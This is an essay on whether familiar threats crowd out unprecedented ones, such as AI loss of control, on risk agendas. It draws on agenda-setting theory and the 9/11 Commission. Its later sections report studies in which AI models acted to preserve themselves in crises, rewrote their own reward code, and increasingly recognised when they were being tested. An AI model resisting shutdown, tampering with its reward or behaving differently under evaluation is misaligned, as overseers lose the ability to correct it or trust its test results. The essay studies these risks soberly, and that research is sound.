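# Do familiar threats crowd out novel ones on risk agendas?

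## What a risk agenda is and what makes a threat familiar

A risk agenda is the set of threats that an institution gives serious attention, staff, money or rules at a given time. Governments, companies and research bodies all have one, and every agenda leaves some threats out because nobody can prepare for all of them. Some threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, are familiar because they resemble ones that institutions already handle. Others, such as AI systems escaping human control, have no real precedent. The question is whether institutions favour familiar threats, and whether unprecedented ones lose attention as a result.

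Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen. The AI is new, but the threat mostly fits existing offices, laws and tests. Security services have people who work on biological terrorism, the law already forbids making such a weapon, microbiologists know which steps are hard, and AI developers can test whether a model helps with those steps. Now suppose an AI system acts against the intentions of the company running it, copies itself to outside computers and obstructs attempts to shut it down. Few existing offices, laws or tests fit this case. A cybersecurity agency could treat it as an intrusion, though there is no intruder in the usual sense.

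### How a threat gets onto an agenda

Political scientists distinguish several agendas. The public agenda is the broad range of matters that people think deserve the government's attention. Cobb and Elder, in *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (1971), called this the systemic agenda and contrasted it with the institutional agenda, the specific items that a particular body has scheduled for active consideration, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), distinguished the governmental agenda, which holds the subjects that officials take seriously, from the decision agenda, which holds the few that are up for an actual decision. A threat can be on one agenda and not another. Loss of control, for example, might get wide newspaper coverage and occupy a small unit in a ministry but never come to a vote. Even a place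 on the decision agenda doesn't settle the outcome. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate phase, in which one of several competing ideas becomes formal policy.

On institutional agendas, decision makers give priority to what Cobb and Elder call "older items". These are either matters they never resolved, such as medical care in the US Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s, or matters they revise periodically, such as Social Security. Time and attention are limited, so new issues have difficulty getting on the agenda. But "older" describes an item's history on the agenda, not its structure. The AI-designed pathogen, for example, was a new item when officials first heard of it, but they already had most of what they needed to deal with it.

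Cobb and Elder also expected institutional agendas to lag behind public concern, and expected the lag to widen in times of war, depression or technological change. If they are right, new threats will be under-represented in a count taken during rapid technological change, even if nobody is biased against unprecedented threats.

Kingdon explains how issues rise using three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention, which officials notice through indicators such as crime or unemployment rates, feedback on existing programmes, or a sudden event. The policy stream contains the solutions that specialists have worked out. The politics stream contains the partisan balance, pressure from interest groups and elected officials' sense of the national mood. Major change becomes possible when the three streams join in a "window of opportunity".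 A policy entrepreneur often brings them together. This is a person or group that works to get a problem and its preferred solution adopted.

Most policy windows close before anyone can exploit them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), and attention often jumps to another problem before there is time to consider options from scratch. Somebody therefore has to prepare the solution in advance. This probably helps a threat that already has a worked-out response, whatever its size, and hurts one whose specialists are still arguing about definitions. Advocates of a new threat can try to get around this by issue linkage, which means attaching it to a threat already on the agenda. For instance, they might present loss of control as a branch of cybersecurity.

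Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the main account of when policy changes. In decades of American policymaking, they found long periods of little change interrupted by sudden, large shifts, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. The review of the theory by Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, starts from the limits of attention. A political system cannot consider all its issues at once, so it leaves most of them to communities of specialists, which can work on thousands of issues in parallel. Congress and the president take up only one or a few at a time. When a single interest dominates a specialist community, it has a "policy monopoly", and a simple, widely accepted image of the issue helps to sustain it. Civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly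 began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

In a stable period, pressure for change meets resistance and dies down, which is called negative feedback. In a leap, each change amplifies the next, as in Baumgartner and colleagues' example of US crime policy in the late 1960s. Crime was rising, but the period stood out because press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem all rose together, while riots swept many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The reviewers decline to say whether press coverage, hearings or public concern came first, since each reinforced the others. Afterwards the three stopped moving together, and the issue went back to the specialists.

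On this theory, threats are more likely to compete directly for a president's time than for the time of specialists, who can work on different threats at the same time. A low rank on a risk agenda in one year is also weak evidence of permanent neglect, since an issue can stay near the bottom for a long time and then rise suddenly.

Sometimes a single shock sets off the jump. Kingdon called such shocks focusing events, a term he used loosely enough to include powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experiences. In 1997, Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to events that are sudden and relatively rare, cause harm or reveal possible future harm, concentrate that harm on a definable area or community, and become known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. Earthquakes and oil spills easily meet this definition. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), who use it as their standard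 in *During Disaster*, argue that COVID-19 does not, despite its enormous effect on Congress and the media, because it spread over the whole world, it unfolded slowly, and experts had expected something like it.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. Attention also doesn't guarantee action. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings in the United States repeatedly get onto the agenda but seldom lead to changes in the law. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) revised his earlier view that events teach people about the "real" problem behind them. He now argues that large events become symbols, and that the participants in a debate give them whatever meaning suits their goals.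 An AI agent's break-in at another company could serve equally well as a symbol of poor computer security or of losing control of AI.

Existing institutions have an advantage here too. DeLeo and colleagues point out that new legislation after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, since many such laws merely send more money to existing institutions and programmes. If a threat has no institution of its own, there is no organisation in place to receive that money.

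Most of this research concerns governments, especially American government, and it applies only partly to companies and research bodies. They have no elections or national mood, but they do have limited attention. Herbert Simon's work on limited attention, which Baumgartner and Jones built on, covered businesses as well as governments.

### Templates and structural novelty

A threat is familiar when a template for handling it already exists. A template has six components: past cases to reason from, an office with responsibility, a body of experts, some means of measurement or testing, a legal category, and a standard response that people have used or rehearsed. A threat is structurally novel when its way of causing harm fits no existing template. A new instance of a known kind of threat, such as a new strain of influenza, is not structurally novel.

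Familiarity is a matter of degree, since a threat can have some components and lack others. The table scores five threats, giving each component 2 if it is well developed, 1 if it is partial and 0 if it is largely missing. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

| Threat | Past cases | Office | Experts | Measurement | Legal category | Standard response | Total |
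|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| CBRN attack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Unknown pathogen | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The scores are rough judgements, and the totals weight every component equally, which is hard to defend. The order matters more than the gaps.

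Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The World Health Organization has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952, and manufacturers make new flu vaccines every year. Cyberattacks happen daily. Countries have national agencies and criminal laws to deal with them, analysts keep public catalogues of software flaws with severity scores, and any competent security team knows how to isolate machines, patch them and restore the data.

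CBRN attacks are rarer, but there are cases to study, including the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright. The threat is hard to measure, because it is difficult to tell how close a hidden group is to a working weapon, or how much an AI model would help it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, records that in 2025 several AI companies could not rule out from their tests that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Even without a clear result, the companies knew what to do next, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

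An unknown pathogen falls between familiar and novel threats. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against it or study its past outbreaks. Yet it would presumably infect people and spread between them as other pathogens do, so health ministries, international reporting rules, genetic sequencing and quarantine would apply from the first day. An unknown pathogen should rank about as low as loss of control if institutions neglect threats they cannot name, but well above it if they neglect threats without a template.

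Loss of control here means AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control very costly or impossible to regain. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus. Some definitions require a superintelligent machine and others only a sufficiently capable one. The Singapore Consensus, a joint statement by researchers, uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults. Definitions from other industries did not help, since loss of control can mean a skid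 in car safety and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity.

Stix and colleagues therefore sorted the scenarios in the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can still be contained, though this is difficult and perhaps very costly. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. The definition above covers only the bounded and strict degrees.

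On that definition, loss of control scores 0 for past cases, though anyone who counts deviations as precedents would give it a 1. It has a legal category, but only a recent one. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report, and the European code classes it as a systemic risk. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. Loss of control scores 1 for measurement because some developers test for related abilities under their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which they state which severe risks they test for and what they do when a threshold is met. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes these tests less dependable. No standard response has been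 rehearsed yet, since Stix and colleagues are still recommending that governments draw up emergency plans.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that familiar threats crowd out novel ones may mean that familiar threats rank higher on risk agendas, that they rank higher than they deserve, or that attention to them takes attention away from novel threats. Only the last is crowding out in the proper sense.

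If a government office assigns 12 of its 20 analysts to biological threats, two to loss of control and six to everything else, biological threats rank higher on its agenda than loss of control. To compare threats at real institutions, a researcher has to count staff, money, laws, tests or something similar, and say which agenda the count describes, because a threat that dominates speeches may have a tiny budget.

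The headcount doesn't show whether twelve to two is the wrong split. The right split depends on how likely each threat is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that expected harm one more analyst would prevent. Suppose a thirteenth analyst on biology would cut the expected harm from biological threats by 0.1%, and a third analyst on loss of control would cut the expected harm from that by 0.5%. The next analyst would then prevent the same amount of harm in either place if the expected harm from loss of control were one fifth of that from biological threats. If it is larger than that, the post should go to loss of control; if smaller, to biology. Nobody has solid figures for a threat without past cases, so the evidence has to come partly from elsewhere, such as signs that people misjudge risks in a predictable direction. The best-known candidate is the availability heuristic, the tendency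 to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. Experiments on it can show that people tend to err, but they can't establish how many analysts an office should have.

Suppose the office hires four more people for biology. It now has 24 analysts, 16 of them on biology, and the share working on loss of control falls from 10% to 8.3%. The hiring has displaced nobody, because the same two people are still doing the same work. If the director instead moves those two to biology, the total stays at 20 and biology crowds out loss of control, which nobody works on any longer. The share falls in both cases, so someone looking only at percentages could easily mistake the first for a mild version of the second.

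In an intermediate case, the director might have money for four new posts and would have given one to loss of control if there had been no biological scare. Nobody loses a job, but loss of control has two analysts instead of three. This is also crowding out, measured against what would otherwise have happened. Staff lists won't show it, so a researcher would need the draft budget, or a similar office that had the same money and no scare.

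One of these claims can also be true when another is false. Biology might rank first and deserve to. Loss of control might get less attention than it deserves because the director doubts that it is real, in which case cutting the biology team would not get it any more. Moving the two analysts would be crowding out even if it were the right decision. Supporting the third claim therefore requires tracking absolute amounts of attention over time and showing that attention to the novel threat fell, or failed to grow, because attention to the familiar one rose.

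## The case that familiar threats push novel ones off agendas

On this view, four ordinary habits push novel threats off agendas without anyone deciding to ignore them. People judge how likely a threat is from cases they remember or can easily picture, and an unprecedented threat has no cases to remember. Organisations look for trouble where they already have routines, so a threat that belongs to no office has nobody to argue for it in budget talks. Officials who notice it anyway tend to describe it as a version of something they know and overlook what is new about it. Threats that got attention early acquire experts, tests and data, which justify more attention.

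Each link in this chain can hold or fail separately. A ministry might judge a novel danger correctly but have nobody responsible for it, or it might have an office responsible for it that looks for the wrong things.

### Judging by memory

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, applied the point about memory to governments in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by overusing it. Wiener argues that societies can overcome that kind of tragedy by learning from experience to act together, but they can't learn in time from a catastrophe that happens at most once.

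Wiener had set out the mechanisms in an earlier talk at the OECD, *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (2010). The public usually worries more than experts do about unusual risks that are easy to recall, and less about everyday ones. He expects experts to worry more than the public about extremely rare catastrophes, because the public has no event to remember. The neglect is worse because concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, prevention brings politicians and firms little reward in the short run, and institutions that expect to be bailed out, or to perish in the disaster, have little reason to prevent it.

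Most of Wiener's argument depends on how rare and how large a catastrophe is, not on whether a template for it exists. His examples include a global plague, which health ministries have offices and procedures for. The argument therefore explains the neglect of the worst versions of familiar threats about as well as the neglect of novel ones. He also concedes that governments can't address every remote possibility, since the number of scenarios multiplies as the probability falls.

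In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2008) draws on older research about people who live on flood plains. They treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. When dams and levees stopped the smaller floods, people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods did so much damage that average yearly losses rose. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for a similar reason, since nobody has experienced it. This is an inference, because a larger flood is still a familiar kind of threat, and neither the flood research nor the availability experiments on causes of death tested an unfamiliar kind.

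A threat with no precedent can also be easy to picture. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) supposed that films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, and so lead them to overrate scenarios that make good stories. He called this good-story bias. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, although Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. On his account, an AI takeover with armed robots may seem more likely than it is, while a dull loss of control over years of software updates may seem less likely than it is. But he called the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and warned against applying findings about personal risks to the survival of the species.

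Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained in 2005 that the US government was spending money to guard particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Schneier was describing real crowding out, but it favoured threats that officials could picture, whether or not they had happened before.

### Offices and analogies

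Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm with a problem looks for a solution close to the symptoms and close to what it already does. Regulators have similar habits. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, returns to the reasons he and John Graham gave in 1995 why regulators focus on one risk at a time: agencies have a mission and often narrow legal powers, specialists work in separate domains, thinking broadly takes time and effort, and the people affected are often absent from the decision. Wiener and Graham were explaining why regulators overlook the side effects of their own rules, such as the children killed by car airbags that saved adults. But the same reasons apply at least as well to a threat outside every agency's domain.

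Suppose a ministry has to cut its budget by 5%. The heads of biosecurity and cybersecurity can present caseloads, last year's results and a list of what will go wrong if they lose staff, but no one is there to argue for a threat that has no unit. AI laws and company policies partly fit this pattern, since they give thin coverage to risks without a regulatory template. Bostrom doubts that existing institutions would help much against threats to humanity's survival even if they tried, because they developed by trial and error and there is no room for error with such threats.

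Analogy explains how a threat can be on an agenda by name while its new features go unexamined. The standard study is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), about the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong argued that advisers relied heavily on historical analogies to define the situation, assess the stakes, choose a response, and judge its chances, morality and dangers. The most influential analogy was the Korean War. It led advisers to see one state attacking another, to expect that American troops could stop the attack, and to fear that too much force would bring in China, so they preferred to escalate gradually. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and an insurgency. His objections had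 little effect. Khong's explanation is that people choose analogies by surface similarity and then keep them despite contrary evidence.

Khong studied war, so applying his work to risk agendas is again an inference, though a plausible one. If officials class an escaped AI system as a computer intrusion, their security staff will look for an outside attacker and a stolen password. They may never ask whether the system behaves differently when it detects a test. The usual example in public health is Britain's pandemic planning, which centred on influenza. Issue linkage gets a novel threat onto the agenda sooner, but officials may then prepare only for the part of it that they recognise.

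### How early attention compounds

Suppose a ministry has one analyst on each of two equally serious threats. Every year it funds one more post, and each threat's chance of getting it equals its share of the existing analysts, because analysts write the reports that justify new posts. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Each threat's share eventually settles somewhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one threat ends up with more than four fifths of the analysts.

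Part of such a gap is crowding out, since a post given to one threat is unavailable for the other. Ministries don't allot posts by lottery, so the example shows only that a very uneven agenda can arise without any difference in merit.

Research works in a similar way. Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Few researchers produce few data, and a grant committee that sees few data has little reason to fund more researchers. Such a gap may not last, though, because Baumgartner and colleagues found in their research on punctuated equilibrium that stable agendas sometimes change abruptly.

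### The 9/11 Commission's "failure of imagination"

The best-known official statement of this view comes from the US commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important in its executive summary, according to the extract reprinted by OnTheIssues. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, gives the details.

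Before the September 11 attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Senior officials were unsure whether the group was a nastier version of ordinary terrorism or something radically new, and the government never debated the question as a whole. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said one school of thought saw al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Clarke thought this view was badly wrong, but he made the same kind of mistake as the flood-plain residents when, a week before the attacks, he asked the national security adviser to imagine hundreds of Americans dead, not thousands. The available responses didn't fit the threat either. The government knew how to put individuals on trial and how to deter or fight hostile states, but al Qaeda was a loose conspiracy without territory to threaten.

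"Failure of imagination" is a slightly misleading name, because several officials had imagined a suicide hijacking. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed it as a possible al Qaeda operation. They judged it unlikely because the hijackers couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners, a reason that fits traditional hostage-taking. At NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, someone proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the idea as unrealistic and too distracting from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. Their decision is a small but clear case of a familiar threat displacing a novel one.

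In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed methods for anticipating a surprise attack, chiefly by the Soviet Union. Analysts think through how an enemy might strike, list the warning signs of each plan, collect intelligence on those signs and arrange defences. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the agencies regularly applied these methods to al Qaeda, except to its efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not listed flight training on large jets as a warning sign. When the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui in August 2001 after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, the news reached the director of central intelligence but raised no wider alarm.

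All of this looks more damning in hindsight. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood at a drawbridge. Among people given only the information the city had, 76% thought precautions unnecessary. Among those also told that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, and telling people to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. The Commission was also studying a threat that came true, so it had no reason to count the novel threats that agencies had imagined and set aside and that never happened. Without that count, nobody can tell whether agencies set aside too many.

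### Slow and diffuse threats

Some writers extend the argument to threats that build up gradually and have no single cause. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. As Nathaniel Cooke summarises her criteria in an introduction to risk research, sexy risks fit clearly within an academic discipline, arrive suddenly and have a technological cause or cure. Unsexy risks cut across disciplines, build up slowly and come mainly from people's behaviour, so no existing institution can simply take charge of them. In a 2019 conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann adds that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect unsexy ones, play them down or recast them as something else.

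Her typology fits the simple version of the view poorly, because she classes hostile AI takeover as "sexy". It has no past cases and no rehearsed response, but computer scientists and philosophers study it. She is criticising catastrophe research, where a threat may get attention as long as some discipline studies it. To get onto a ministry's agenda, it also needs a responsible office and a legal power. Loss of control could therefore be familiar to researchers but novel to ministries. Her main example of neglect, human overpopulation, is weak, since the United Nations expects the world's population to peak this century. Climate change, another of her unsexy risks, has had its own UN treaty since 1992.

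Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and putting them in an earthquake zone creates exposure. They argue that researchers on existential risk concentrate on hazards, especially single events that could kill everyone, but that civilisations may instead collapse in a "boring" way, through slow and interacting weaknesses such as dependence on a few staple crops.

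Liu and colleagues also describe how attention to one path could reduce attention to the others. A simple technical remedy lets policymakers who lack the will for harder reforms take a symbolic step and stop there. AI research, one of their examples, has concentrated on how to control a superintelligence, a machine more capable than any human. This focus on loss of control can overshadow other dangers, such as AI surveillance that reveals the location of hidden nuclear weapons and so makes deterrence less stable. Liu and colleagues don't say that researchers should drop the spectacular hazards, and they don't measure attention. But if they and Kuhlemann are even partly right, a single identifiable cause may help a threat get onto an agenda as much as a precedent does.

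### When institutions adopt novel threats

Anyone who holds that familiar threats push novel ones off agendas has to explain why institutions have sometimes taken unprecedented threats very seriously. Bostrom recalls that before the first atomic test, there was concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Wiener lists contamination from outer space as a possible tragedy of the uncommons, yet NASA quarantined the first crews to return from the Moon for about three weeks in case they carried harmful microbes. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that might fail in the year 2000.

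In each case, something compensated for the lack of precedent. The Manhattan Project's physicists were experts on the reaction they feared and could calculate whether it would sustain itself. NASA borrowed quarantine from public health. The year-2000 problem had a fixed date, a known cause and plenty of programmers who could fix it.

In the 9/11 Commission's account, the few weeks around the end of 1999 were an exception, when the US government as a whole mobilised against terrorism. Jordan had arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives over the Canadian border, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. Television news covered both stories, and the FBI shared information it normally withheld. Then the government relaxed. Intelligence chiefs tried to raise the alarm again in the summer of 2001, but the public heard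 very little and no case like Ressam's came to light. The Commission also partly attributes the earlier mobilisation to nervousness about year-2000 computer failures. If so, concern about one threat increased attention to another instead of crowding it out.

Defenders of this view have to say in advance what can substitute for precedent in getting a novel threat onto an agenda. Otherwise they can explain every neglected threat by its novelty and every adopted one by some substitute, and no evidence will count against them. The cases above suggest four substitutes: a calculation that experts accept, a borrowed procedure, a fixed date and a publicised near miss. If the view is right, a novel threat with none of these will stay near the bottom of the agenda, however serious experts think it is.

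### What the view predicts

| Link | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Of two threats that experts rate as equally serious, people rank the one with remembered cases higher | Rankings follow the experts' estimates whether or not anyone remembers a case |
| Ownership | Giving a threat its own office raises spending on it, even without new evidence of danger | Spending rises before the office exists, or the office makes no difference |
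| Analogy | Once officials file a novel threat under an old heading, money goes to the features that the two share | Officials also fund work on the features that have no counterpart |
| Accumulation | Early gaps in staffing widen while estimates of the danger stay the same | Gaps open and close as the estimates change |

All four predictions could come true without any crowding out. A government might neglect loss of control for all of these reasons and neglect it just as much if biological weapons had never existed. One threat can displace another only if both draw on the same limited staff, money or time. The best test is therefore to look at institutions where an epidemic or a large cyberattack has raised spending on a familiar threat. If crowding out occurs, their work on novel threats should shrink, or grow more slowly than at similar institutions that had no such shock.

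## The case that familiar threats come first on their merits

A ministry may put biological weapons and cyberattacks ahead of loss of control because its staff have worked out that effort on the familiar threats prevents more harm, which is a better reason than habit.

Those who put familiar threats first could point to a good deal of evidence. Terrorists have used nerve gas and anthrax, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Defenders also know where to interrupt an attack. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials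 would help whether or not the attacker uses AI. They also recall that computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage. Better patching, automated testing, safer browsers and payments to people who report flaws reduced the danger without restricting access to computers.

Suppose two threats would do equal harm. The familiar one has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one team could cut that chance by a fifth. The novel one has a 2% chance, but the same team could cut it by only a twentieth. The team would lower the yearly chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points if it worked on the familiar threat and by 0.1 if it worked on the novel one, so it should work on the familiar threat even though that threat is half as likely.

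The answer changes if the novel threat would do more than twice as much harm as the familiar one. People who put loss of control first usually think it would do far more, since in the extreme case it kills everyone. The answer can also change once one team is already working on the familiar threat. If that team has used up the easiest measures and brought the threat down to 0.8%, a second team might remove only a tenth of what is left. That averts 0.08 percentage points, less than the 0.1 available on the novel threat, so the second team should work on the novel one. Even when the arithmetic puts familiar threats first, it rarely justifies having nobody work on a serious novel threat.

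### How good the evidence on loss of control is

The 2% in the example is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) conducted the most systematic review of the experimental evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They identified eight properties that would make it possible for people to lose control of an AI system, based on published accounts of how this might happen, and assessed 19 studies of those properties. They count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This is a broader definition than one that requires control to be very hard or impossible to regain.

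Three authors separately scored each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on three kinds of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, such as deception rather than the repetition of memorised text. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Mostly "proceed with caution" scores made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result, and mostly "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

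Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 judgements in all. Sixteen were rated weakly plausible and none highly plausible. The table gives the overall verdict on each property, along with the verdicts a stricter and a more generous scorer might have reached.

| Property | Meaning | Judgements | Verdict | Strict scorer | Generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting on its own | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
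| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training rewards it | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
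| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control itself as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability, so it can't replace the 2% in the example. They also didn't combine the eight verdicts into an estimate, because there is no tested model of how the properties interact.

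The main weakness was external validity, on which no study scored "reasonable". Lynch and colleagues (2025), for instance, put 16 leading models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goals, and the models acted to preserve themselves. But the set-up may have shown how models solve a problem with only one solution, rather than how much they resist shutdown. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some went on to rewrite the code that computed their own reward. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

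Two of the six reviewers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. If a sympathetic team finds only weak support in a favourable sample, the case for putting better-documented threats first gets stronger. However, the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review covers none of the AI agent incidents of 2026. Its most negative verdict, on situational awareness, already looks doubtful because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

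The reviewers also did not grade biological and cyber threats in the same way. A test of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon would probably be marked down for external validity too, because a responsible laboratory would not let the novice complete the weapon.

Another complaint is that accounts of loss of control don't explain how the harm would happen. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI safety researchers mostly show that a catastrophe is conceivable, describing a machine with the wrong goals but not how it would turn them into large-scale damage. A reader could reasonably conclude that governments can wait for clearer signs. Dubber and Lazar don't want governments to wait, because they think people could lose control of autonomous military hacking systems long before anyone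 builds a superintelligence. They set out step by step how such a system could wipe an electoral commission's servers and backups, and they expect states to design these systems mainly to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. Researchers can therefore fill part of the gap, although Dubber and Lazar do so with a threat that cybersecurity agencies would largely recognise.

### Resilience or scenarios

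Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed case against organising policy around such scenarios, first in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle that. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements later resolved the question. They argue that a 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects the unpredictability of events. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work.

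Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of arithmetic used above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. For AI catastrophe there are no past cases and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from a shock, whatever causes it. A hospital that can restore its records quickly is better off whether the intruder is a teenager, a foreign army or an escaped AI system.

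If they are right, work on familiar threats also protects against novel ones. Suppose the work on the familiar threat by the team in the example also removed a fortieth of the novel threat's 2%. The team would then avert another 0.05 percentage points, for a total of 0.25.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group that expects much faster AI progress, disputes how far this protection extends. Defenders in ordinary cybersecurity assume that most attackers have limited resources and that their own tools are trustworthy. Spy agencies can't assume either, so they also check whether their own agents are working for the enemy. If the AI systems guarding a network are misaligned too, stronger defences may not help. Ordinary defences probably cover much of the risk from a clumsy runaway agent but little of the risk from a system more capable than its defenders.

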